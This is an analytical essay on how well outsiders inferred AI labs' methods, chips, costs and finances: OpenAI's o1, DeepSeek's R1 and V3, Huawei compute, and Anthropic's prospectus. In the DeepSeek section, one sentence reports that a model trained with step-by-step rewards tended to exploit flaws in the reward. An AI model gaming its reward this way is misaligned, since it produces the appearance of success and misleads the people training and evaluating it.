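Metz (2024) reported at o1's release that OpenAI had called it "Strawberry" internally. OpenAI has not published a history connecting Strawberry to Q*, so scoring the guesses about Q* against o1 assumes that Q* led to o1. The timing, the subject and the people involved make that likely.

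OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question test for strong high-school students. The table also includes the results DeepSeek published four months later.

| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
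| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 71.0% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | – |

The version the public could use in September 2024 was o1-preview, but some reports gave it the scores of the better model, o1. Digital Trends reported that o1-preview had answered 83% of the questions, which was o1's result after a majority vote.

OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to use its chain of thought well, meaning the text in which it works through a problem. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI raised the AIME score to 93% by generating 1,000 answers to each question and ranking them with a learned scoring function, much as its 2021 verifier had done. But o1 had already scored 74% with a single answer to each question.

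Three of the researchers gave more detail in Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown said that the team had long discussed how to make a model notice its mistakes and try another approach. He said that when they simply let it think for longer, it developed these abilities largely by itself. Lightman, the first author of the May 2023 paper on step-by-step verification, recalled that a model trained this way had beaten all the special-purpose systems the team had built for mathematics. Brown said that AlphaGo's tree search suited Go but not poker, and that o1's way of thinking was far more general.

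The researchers also explained the name Strawberry. As far as Lightman knew, someone had been eating strawberries when the team needed a code name. Some people had instead connected the code name with a popular test in which language models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

After o1's release, Lambert still thought that the model used step-by-step rewards and a shallow search. He changed his mind in December, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. OpenAI's graph of accuracy against thinking time had seemed to show that the company could control how much o1 searched. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI could have produced the same graph by sampling many ordinary answers and grouping them by length. He proposed that o1 wrote one long chain of thought and learned mainly from problems with checkable answers. His own experiments with such training had produced phrases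 like "wait, let me check that". He thought OpenAI might still have used feedback on individual steps to prepare early examples.

### DeepSeek's simpler recipe

DeepSeek tested nearly the same proposal at scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on the company's existing language model. The researchers trained the first, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, with no examples of good reasoning. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but not for individual reasoning steps.

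The model wrote several answers to each question, and the researchers compared each answer's reward with those of the others:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for one answer and A is its advantage. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the group size as 16 answers. If four are correct and score 1 while the other twelve score 0, ignoring format, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

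R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training (77.9% in the later version of the paper). Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its work, much as Brown had said of o1. However, its answers sometimes mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and added more stages. In one of these, it kept the model's good solutions and trained on them, as in STaR. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME and the December 2024 version of o1 scored 79.2%, a difference of about a tenth of one question. On GPQA Diamond, o1 led 75.7% to 71.5%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty using o1 from mainland China.

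DeepSeek had also tried the two main methods in the outside reconstructions, step-by-step rewards and tree search. With step-by-step rewards, the researchers struggled to define a step, to tell whether a step was correct, and to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. Tree search was difficult because a language model has vastly more possible continuations to consider than a chess program. When the researchers limited how far the search could branch, the model sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a second model to judge partial solutions well enough to guide the first. They cautioned that their failures did not prove that either method was unworkable.

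Other researchers got results with versions of the method that outsiders had guessed. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) combined step rewards with tree search to collect better training data. Another team built a system, which it also called Q*, that used estimated Q-values to guide its choice of reasoning steps. According to *Musing 55*, this system did better on MATH than choosing the best of several complete answers. Outsiders can therefore devise a method that works without discovering what the secret project did.

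The same caution applies to R1. It shows that rewarding final answers was enough to match o1 on mathematics, but it cannot prove that OpenAI used those rewards alone. The R1 paper has had unusually close scrutiny, because outside scientists reviewed it before Nature published it in September 2025 (Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

### Scoring the guesses about method

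| Guess | Main evidence at the time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning would improve a language model's reasoning | OpenAI's papers, Brown's background | Right |
| The model would use more computation while answering | The Information's leak, the 2021 paper | Right |
| Brown and the mathematics team were involved | Hiring, posts, lists of authors | Right |
| The model would learn from its own successful solutions, as in STaR | The name | Partly right |
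| It would learn from a reward for each step | The May 2023 paper | Wrong |
| It would search a tree of steps, like AlphaGo | The name, Brown's background | Wrong |
| It would combine Q-learning with A* | The name | Wrong |

The three "wrong" scores are less certain than the three "right" ones, because OpenAI has never fully described o1's training. The STaR guess is only partly right because STaR discards wrong answers, whereas reinforcement learning also uses them. Outsiders identified the right people from hiring evidence, since Brown and Lightman both worked on o1. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* also reports that people consider MathGen instrumental to the company's reasoning models. But Brown's earlier work was a poor guide to the method. He joined OpenAI to make language models think for longer, and he and his colleagues tried several ways of doing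 it.

The May 2023 paper misled outsiders for a similar reason. It was the latest published result, so they assumed OpenAI had built on it directly. But the paper used step scores to choose among finished solutions and explicitly left training the solver with reinforcement learning for later work. Understanding AI noticed that a computer could easily check final answers in MATH but not intermediate steps. It saw this as an obstacle to a breakthrough, but rewarding only the final answer would have avoided the problem.

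### Scoring the guesses about capability

Guesses about Q*'s abilities varied much more. The supposed letter's warning about a threat to humanity was a large overestimate if it referred to anything like o1. Human judges strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics and coding, but not for some writing tasks. Lightman said o1 was better than he was at mathematics but worse at software engineering.

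Some sceptics underestimated AI's progress. Wenda Li, an AI lecturer at Edinburgh, said in November 2023 that researchers lacked the algorithms, and even the right architectures, to solve mathematical problems reliably with AI (OODA Loop). Less than a year later, o1 solved 94.8% of the problems in a MATH test, giving one answer to each. R1, which was built on an existing language model without a new architecture, then reached a similar level.

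Understanding AI came closer. It doubted that Q* was the crucial step to human-level AI but correctly thought it might be an important step towards general reasoning. It was too pessimistic in thinking that a general reasoner would probably need a more fundamental design change to learn from failed attempts at a problem. A model that writes one long chain of reasoning can do this because its earlier mistakes stay in its context, whereas a tree search that deletes a failed branch loses what it learned there. The video's maker had correctly predicted that OpenAI's method would push scores on MATH towards 100%.

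Expectations rose too far again after o1's success. In January 2025 the writer Gwern Branwen suggested that OpenAI might have "broken out" and that its next models, o4 or o5, could automate AI research, as Fortune (2025) reported. Brown replied that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". OpenAI released no model that year that could do AI research without people, so the forecast was at least too early.

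### Job advertisements as evidence

In September 2023, two months before the leak, Brown had advertised for engineers to work on multi-step reasoning in language models. Anyone who saw the post could have learned the direction of OpenAI's research a year before o1. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) studied job postings systematically for Epoch AI in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, using positions open in early March 2026.

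| What the postings suggested | Openings | Related announcement before March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip | 15 | Purchase of Jony Ive's hardware company, May 2025 |
| OpenAI: its own chips | 21 | Partnership with Broadcom, October 2025 |
| OpenAI: robots, some perhaps with soft parts | 7 | – |
| OpenAI: new social products | 2 | Sora video app, September 2025 |
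| OpenAI: a platform for jobs and skills certificates | 1 | Plans for such a platform, September 2025 |
| DeepMind: glasses with voice commands | 2 | Google's prototype glasses, May 2025 |
| DeepMind: a humanoid robot with dexterous hands | 9 | Robotics models and a humanoid partnership, March 2025 |

The outlines of most of these projects were already public, so the job postings deserve little credit for detecting them, but they did add details. One advertisement for OpenAI's device mentioned imaging for battery-powered hardware, and another mentioned running AI models on the device itself. Two manufacturing-related openings in Singapore suggested that the project had moved beyond design. Only a finished product can confirm such details, and a company can change its design after advertising a job.

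The inferences about DeepMind's robotics research are more secure than those about its products. Its job postings are consistent with building its own humanoid, but it would need similar specialists to write software for a partner's robot. The data firm Zeki later counted staff moves and found DeepMind gaining ground in robotics, which supports the view that the laboratory was expanding this work but does not show who would build the robot.

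Denain and Hutcheson also inferred from Anthropic's lack of openings for chip designers that it had no chip project of its own. That inference was reasonable for March 2026, but a company can start such a project quickly by buying a team or hiring a supplier. Anthropic's openings for "new product categories" and consumer products showed only that it was looking for ideas.

The number of openings is a poor measure of a project's size. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, 20 openings could belong to a large team or to one that does not yet exist, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Research made up 7% of OpenAI's openings and 12% of Anthropic's, while sales and related jobs made up 28% and 31%. Those figures show where the companies wanted to add people, not how they divided their existing staff.

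Some postings gave clues about training methods, as Brown's had in 2023. Anthropic sought people to build realistic environments in which models could practise long tasks, and OpenAI sought researchers to develop reinforcement learning with simulators and self-play. An outsider could infer from these that both companies were extending the approach behind o1 to new kinds of work, but not how well it was going.

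## DeepSeek's chips, costs and standing, 2023 to 2026

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model matched o1 at mathematics, publishes more about its work than OpenAI or Anthropic. Outsiders still disagreed in early 2025 about what its models had cost and how many chips it had. In December 2024 the company reported that the final training run of its V3 model had used 2,048 chips and cost $5.6 million. A month later the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips and $1.6 billion worth of servers. These figures can both be true, because DeepSeek's cover one training run and SemiAnalysis's cover all the hardware available to the company, though many readers thought the second set refuted the first.

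### Expectations before V3

In 2024 the usual view was that Chinese laboratories trailed American ones by one to three years. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in May that the United States was probably two or three years ahead. That summer DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said people often put the gap at one or two years. The US had also restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, so Chinese laboratories seemed unlikely to catch up quickly.

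A few outsiders thought more highly of DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, from November 2024, called it the Chinese laboratory to watch. The article noted that a preview of R1 had beaten OpenAI's reasoning model on several tests, and that DeepSeek's low prices had started a price war in China. It also repeated a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that the company had at least 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. The article appeared a month before V3, so it deserves more credit than the many explanations that came afterwards.

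Some of the evidence had been public for longer. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading and bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before any export restrictions. Chinese readers could learn about the purchase from 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with Liang published that May. Microsoft's 2020 supercomputer for OpenAI also had 10,000 GPUs, so anyone who knew both figures had reason to take the hedge fund seriously.

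DeepSeek's earlier models were better evidence, because anyone could download and test them. V2, released in May 2024, introduced a technique that cut the working memory needed for each query by about 93%. It also performed unusually well for its training compute. When Epoch AI later estimated that compute from V2's test scores, the estimate was 4.6 times too high, because V2 scored as well as a typical model trained with that much more. One such result could come from luck or from training data that resembled the tests. Still, outsiders had the published figures seven months before V3 and could have noticed that DeepSeek was getting more out of its chips than most developers.

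### The $5.6 million run

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for China, with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections to other chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek runs most of its own data centres, so this figure estimates what the chip time would have cost to rent, rather than what the company spent. The company stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

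Outsiders could check whether that many hours would have been enough. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it processed 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The pre-training hours amount to 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged

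3.3 × 10²⁴ / (9.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

An H800 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's claim implies that its chips averaged 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek used a mixture of precisions, so the fair figure is somewhere between the two. The usual range is 30–50%, so the claim didn't require unusually high performance from the chips. A claim of 500,000 chip-hours would have failed the test, because the chips would have had to average 92% of their 8-bit peak.

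The test shows that the reported hours were sufficient, but a wasteful run of twice the length could have produced the same model. The test also depends on the number of training tokens, which only DeepSeek knows, although outsiders can count V3's parameters because the company published them. If V3 had been trained on 30 trillion tokens, the chips would have had to run at about 70% of their 16-bit peak or 35% of their 8-bit peak to finish in the reported hours, which is harder to believe but not impossible.

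Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek r1* makes a simpler check by multiplying DeepSeek's reported 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens by 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 2.66 million chip-hours, or about $5.3 million. This confirms only that the company's numbers agree with one another. The calculation from FLOP is a stronger test because it also uses the chip's speed, which DeepSeek could not choose.

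### The other 48,000 chips

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) presented SemiAnalysis's estimate at the end of January 2025, when R1 had made DeepSeek famous. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had orders for many more H20s, a weaker chip that was then the only Hopper model Nvidia could still sell in China. It put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and of operating them at $944 million. It was more confident that the companies had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

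| What the figure measures | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used to train V3 | 2,048 | DeepSeek |
| Rental value of V3's final run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| Extra training to turn V3 into R1 | $294,000 | DeepSeek |
| Chips available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer | About 50,000, some on order | Patel and colleagues |
| Cost of all their servers | About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues |

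Ten thousand H800s can supply about 88 million chip-hours a year, and V3's final run would have taken 3% of them. The rest were available for experiments, trading and answering users' questions. Patel and colleagues called the headline figure of $6 million wrong, and compared it to quoting the price of one component as the cost of a whole product. They were right about the headlines, though DeepSeek had never presented the figure as its total cost. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* treated the larger fleet as evidence against DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency. It also attributed V3's chips and cost to R1.

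A fair comparison is between the costs of final training runs, excluding the research behind them. According to Patel and colleagues, that cost was tens of millions of dollars for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3's run was therefore several times cheaper than that of a model it roughly matched, regardless of DeepSeek's other spending.

Neither figure shows how much it cost to develop V3, including failed experiments, which was what interested investors most. Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a large model. If so, the computing for V3 was worth at least $28 million, not counting salaries. DeepSeek has not disclosed the actual amount.

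The fleet of 50,000 also has less computing power than its size suggests. Analysts often convert chips into H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. An H800 counts as one and an H20 as about 0.15. If 30,000 of the chips were H20s, the whole fleet would be worth about 24,500 H100s. This unit ignores memory, though, and the H20 is better at serving users than the conversion implies because it has more memory than the H100.

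### What R1 added

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not say how much computing power it had used for the reinforcement learning that gave the model its reasoning ability. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek withheld the figure deliberately, because it would have revealed that the company had more chips than its public story suggested.

DeepSeek first reported R1's training compute in September 2025, in the version of the R1 paper that Nature published. The total was 147,000 H800-hours on 512 chips, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. That is about 5% of the hours V3 took, and 512 chips could supply them in 12 days. If the figure is right, disclosing it would not have exposed any hidden chips. Like the V3 figure, it leaves out failed experiments. Outsiders can't check it the way they can check V3's, because they can't tell from a model's parameters how many practice answers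 it wrote during training.

Some readers then repeated January's mistake by taking $294,000 as the full cost of a reasoning model. R1 was built on V3's base model, so the figure for V3 should be added, which brings the total to about $5.9 million.

### From four months behind to more than a year

R1 appeared four months after OpenAI announced o1. That lag is much shorter than people had assumed in 2024, but it compares only released models. OpenAI had already shown results from o3, which Patel and colleagues considered far better than o1 or R1. They thought DeepSeek had moved quickly because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and still offered large gains for little computing. They expected the gap to widen once the leading companies had scaled up the method.

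In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The center also found that one smaller OpenAI model cost users 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. This is consistent with V3's low training cost, because a model that was cheap to train may still need many tokens to finish a task. The evaluators worked for a government that wanted American companies to win, but anyone can download the DeepSeek models, so others could repeat much of the work.

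The most detailed later evidence comes from leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors, which spread online in July 2026. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that, according to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. Liang wanted to reduce the gap to three to six months.

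If that estimate is honest, Patel and colleagues were right that the gap would widen. But neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, and Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, could not verify them. They did learn that DeepSeek had suspended a fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports. His reaction suggests that the leak was real, but it doesn't show that every number in it is correct.

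Liang was also judging American projects from outside. According to the minutes, he said the largest models had roughly 800 billion active parameters, about ten times as many as China's best. No American company has published such a figure. Liang may have heard it from someone who knew, or he may have inferred it using the same sort of methods Western analysts apply to him.

The minutes also bear on the old dispute about the fleet. They give DeepSeek the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the two months before the meeting. Before then it would have had fewer than 10,000, less than half of what SemiAnalysis's estimate implied for early 2025. Several things could explain the difference:

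- SemiAnalysis included chips that High-Flyer used for trading.
- Some of the H20s may never have arrived, because the US began to require export licences for them in April 2025.
- Liang was asking investors for money to buy computing power, and a small fleet made both the need and his team's efficiency look greater.

Each of these would make the two figures closer than they look. However, the minutes do not define an "H-series" equivalent. If the unit was the H20, the 20,000 would equal only about 3,000 H100s, and the gap would be wider. The estimate of 50,000 is no better confirmed. ChinaTalk's November 2024 number and SemiAnalysis's January 2025 number both came from Patel, so they count as one estimate.

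### Which chips trained V4?

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training. Huawei did not specify whether this included the expensive pre-training or only the later stages.

The minutes help a little. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, which Liang reportedly equated with about 4,000 of Nvidia's newest generation. Cunningham tested this ratio and found that it depended on the work. For answering users, one Nvidia GB300 matches about three Ascend 950s, so a ratio of four to one is reasonable. For training frontier models, it matches eight to ten, because training needs more arithmetic and constant communication between chips. The 16,000 Ascends would then be equivalent to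 only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

Cunningham concluded that Huawei's chips could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training, but found no evidence that V4's pre-training had run on them. DeepSeek still seemed to keep Nvidia chips for its most important runs. Liang also reportedly said that his company needed Huawei's chips less than its competitors because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If he did, any count of DeepSeek's chips based on legal sales would be too low by an amount outsiders cannot know.

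The arithmetic used for V3 is less conclusive for other Chinese models whose developers disclose less. Meituan, a food-delivery company, said in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It reported using over 35 trillion tokens and an average of 48 billion active parameters, which implies about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It did not name the chip but said it had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's newer chips, which have at least 112. Cunningham inferred that Meituan had used Huawei's older 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something similar. Assuming 30% utilization and allowing for breakdowns, he calculated that training would have taken about a month. Meituan's claim is therefore feasible, but unlike DeepSeek, it has not published a training time to compare with his estimate.

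For Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, even the number of training tokens is unknown. Cunningham assumed it was the same as LongCat's, 35 trillion, and used K3's 104 billion active parameters to estimate a little over 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Moonshot used twice as many tokens, the true figure is twice as high.

### Huawei's largest site, seen from above

Outsiders can study the supply of Chinese chips more easily than any one laboratory's share of it. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI published *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which compares Horinger with SpaceX's Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye describe Horinger as one of the largest AI sites in China, but do not expect it to come near Colossus 2 before 2028.

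Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* sets out the evidence building by building. Analysts first looked for cooling equipment, since AI chips give off far more heat than ordinary servers. Only two of the site's three zones had enough of it. The analysts then estimated each building's power from its cooling towers. To decide whether a building was running, they looked for condensed vapour, parked cars and coloured smears over the fans. The smears appear when fans are spinning, because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment and catches the blades in a different place each time.

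| Date | New building in operation | Site's power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives the American site 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts in August 2026. Horinger thus had 18% of its power but 7% of its computing capacity. Satellite evidence supports the power comparison. The further gap in computing capacity comes from Epoch AI's assumption that Horinger runs Huawei's 910B and 910C chips, which do about 40% as much work per megawatt as the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2. For Building 6, Epoch AI took a reported capacity of 100,000 chips and counted 76% of it, the reported share of racks in use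 across the district.

Huawei has not disclosed the site's capacity, so nobody can check Epoch AI's estimate. But even if Horinger had three times as much computing power as estimated, it would still have less than a quarter of Colossus 2's.

A single site is weaker evidence about the whole country. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had already given the same figure for 2026. Part of the reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips require. Epoch AI estimates that the gap in usable supply is 73-fold in 2026 and expects it to fall to 11-fold by 2028.

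None of these ratios compares China with the United States, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia's chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia made over a million H20s for China in the nine months before January 2025. Those alone would equal about 150,000 H100s, nearly twice what Epoch AI sees at Horinger.

### How well chips predicted DeepSeek's models

Chip counts were a good guide to who could compete. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s showed that it might be able to develop large models in 2023, when most people abroad had never heard of it. Outsiders could also correctly infer from the national chip shortage that Chinese developers would be constrained in the following years. If the minutes are genuine, Liang himself blamed all of DeepSeek's disadvantages on a lack of computing power.

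Chips were a poor guide to how good DeepSeek's models would be. In early 2023, McAleese forecast that a model trained with 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would score about 79% on the MMLU test. V3 used less than that and scored 88.5%, above the original GPT-4, which had used about six times as much compute. Much of the difference is due to V3 being newer. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about fourfold each year. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 more than two years before DeepSeek released V3, and at that rate V3 would have needed only a twenty-fifth of GPT-4's compute to equal it.

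General progress in efficiency explains only part of V3's low training compute. Meta's Llama 3 405B, released five months earlier, used nearly 12 times as much compute, yet V3 beat every other open model in DeepSeek's own tests. A fourfold annual improvement accounts for less than a factor of two over five months. Some of the remaining difference came from V3's design, which uses a small share of its parameters at a time, and some came from training on other models' output. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on reasoning generated by an early version of R1, and Patel and colleagues believed that some of V3's data came from OpenAI's models.

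An outsider could have reached the right answer from a large overestimate. Someone who believed SemiAnalysis's count in late 2024, and assumed that DeepSeek had trained V3 on all 20,000 of the full-strength chips for two months, would have overestimated its compute tenfold, at about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so they would have correctly predicted that V3 would be better than GPT-4.

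## Anthropic's computing and revenue before and after its prospectus

Nobody has confirmed the leaked minutes that describe DeepSeek's chips, but Anthropic published its own accounts on 26 October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. American companies apply on Form S-1, which contains a prospectus for investors. Outsiders can check earlier estimates of Anthropic's revenue and spending on computing against its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and the amendments to it.

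An S-1 must include audited accounts for past full years, but most of the interesting figures are newer. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the statements for 2026 are unaudited. Regulators do not vouch for them either. Anthropic also had a reason to make its finances look good, because it was preparing to sell about 801 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). However, misstating its accounts would have carried legal risks.

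### How close the leaks came

Palazzolo pointed out in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* that reporters had already published many of the details in the prospectus. In June, when Anthropic had submitted only a confidential draft, Smalera (2026) tried to reconstruct it in *Anthropic's S-1* from press reports and other companies' filings. In September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) added up Anthropic's announced computing deals. Anthropic itself showed investors a third-quarter revenue figure shortly before it filed.

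| Quantity | Figure before the filing | Filing | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion (leak) | $4.73 billion | 1.01 |
| Revenue, second quarter | $10.9 billion (leaked projection) | $11.56 billion | 1.06 |
| Operating profit, second quarter | $559 million (leaked projection) | $974 million | 1.7 |
| Revenue, third quarter | $16.8 billion (shown to investors) | $16.96 billion | 1.01 |
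| Minimum spending with Amazon | Over $100 billion | $110.0 billion | At most 1.1 |
| All computing commitments | Over $180 billion (announced deals) | $895.4 billion | At most 5.0 |

The first-quarter figure in the filing column is first-half revenue minus second-quarter revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts first-half revenue at $16.286 billion.

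The profit projection looks much worse than the revenue projection, even though the costs it implied were nearly right. Revenue of $10.9 billion and a profit of $559 million imply costs of $10.34 billion, and actual costs were $10.58 billion, about 2% higher. Profit was a small difference between large revenue and large costs, so a slight error in either could change it a great deal. Judging the leak by its profit figure alone would therefore make the source seem poorly informed.

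These leaks were accurate largely because they began as Anthropic's own numbers. They show that reporters had good sources, not that an outsider could have worked the numbers out. Outsiders did make one small, successful inference. Anthropic left third-quarter revenue out of the October version but described it as 86 times the revenue of the last quarter of 2024. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) converted this to about $16.9 billion on the day of the filing, and Anthropic reported $16.956 billion a week later. A multiple rounded to 86 must lie between 85.5 and 86.5, so the method could hardly have missed by more than about $0.1 billion.

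Other companies' filings were the best independent source. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026. The most useful was probably SpaceX's prospectus. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in May, SpaceX said Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing, with a lower fee in May and June. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, or 38% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. Outsiders had a firm figure for a large part of Anthropic's computing costs five months before it published any accounts.

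### Run-rates and recognised revenue

Until October, most of the sales figures Anthropic made public were run-rates. A run-rate is revenue from a short recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* lists run-rates of $1 billion at the end of 2024, $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion early in the second quarter of 2026 and $47 billion in late May.

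The filing gives recognised revenue, which is what the company earned in a period under accounting rules. *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026) lists $386 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025. Someone who treated the run-rate at the end of each year as that year's revenue would have overestimated by a factor of 2.6 for 2024 and 2.0 for 2025. Anthropic could still have reported its run-rates honestly, since its second-quarter revenue in 2026, multiplied by four, is $46.2 billion, within 2% of the run-rate it announced in May.

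An outsider can convert one measure into the other by assuming steady percentage growth between two announcements:

revenue = (R₁ − R₀) / ln(R₁/R₀) × T

Here R₀ and R₁ are the earlier and later run-rates, ln is the natural logarithm and T is the time between them in years. For 2025, the run-rates of $1 billion and $9 billion give $3.6 billion, which is too low by a factor of 1.3. Revenue grew fastest early that year, so the company earned more than it would have with steady growth. For the first quarter of 2026, the run-rates of $9 billion and $30 billion give $4.4 billion, which is too low by a factor of 1.08. These estimates were made after the actual revenue was known, but they need only figures that were public by the spring.

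Growth rates can mislead in the same way. InterCapital reports that Dario Amodei told CNBC the business had grown "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026. According to the filing, revenue in that quarter was 12.6 times that of a year earlier and 2.3 times that of the previous quarter. Amodei was probably describing an annualised rate, since the run-rate had roughly tripled in three months and tripling every quarter gives 81-fold growth in a year.

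Less obviously, reported revenue also depends on whether a company counts sales gross or net. Many customers buy Claude through the marketplaces of cloud companies, which keep part of the price. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of expense under gross accounting, or $80 of revenue under net accounting. Its profit is the same either way. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic records these sales gross, so its revenue is not directly comparable with that of a rival that records them net. Gross accounting also makes computing costs look smaller relative to revenue. If 30% of sales went through marketplaces on these terms, revenue would be 6% lower under net accounting.

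### Computing costs and gross margin

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Revenue rose much faster. Parekh calculates that the company spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. That figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, when computing cost $9.86 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

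Outsiders had been more interested in gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Before the filing appeared, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated it at about 44% for the second quarter. Gross margin can't be calculated from the computing bill, because the bill seems to cover training and research as well as serving customers. Otherwise, the $2.51 spent on computing per dollar of revenue in early 2025 would be hard to explain, since a company would have little reason to sell answers for well under half of what they cost to produce.

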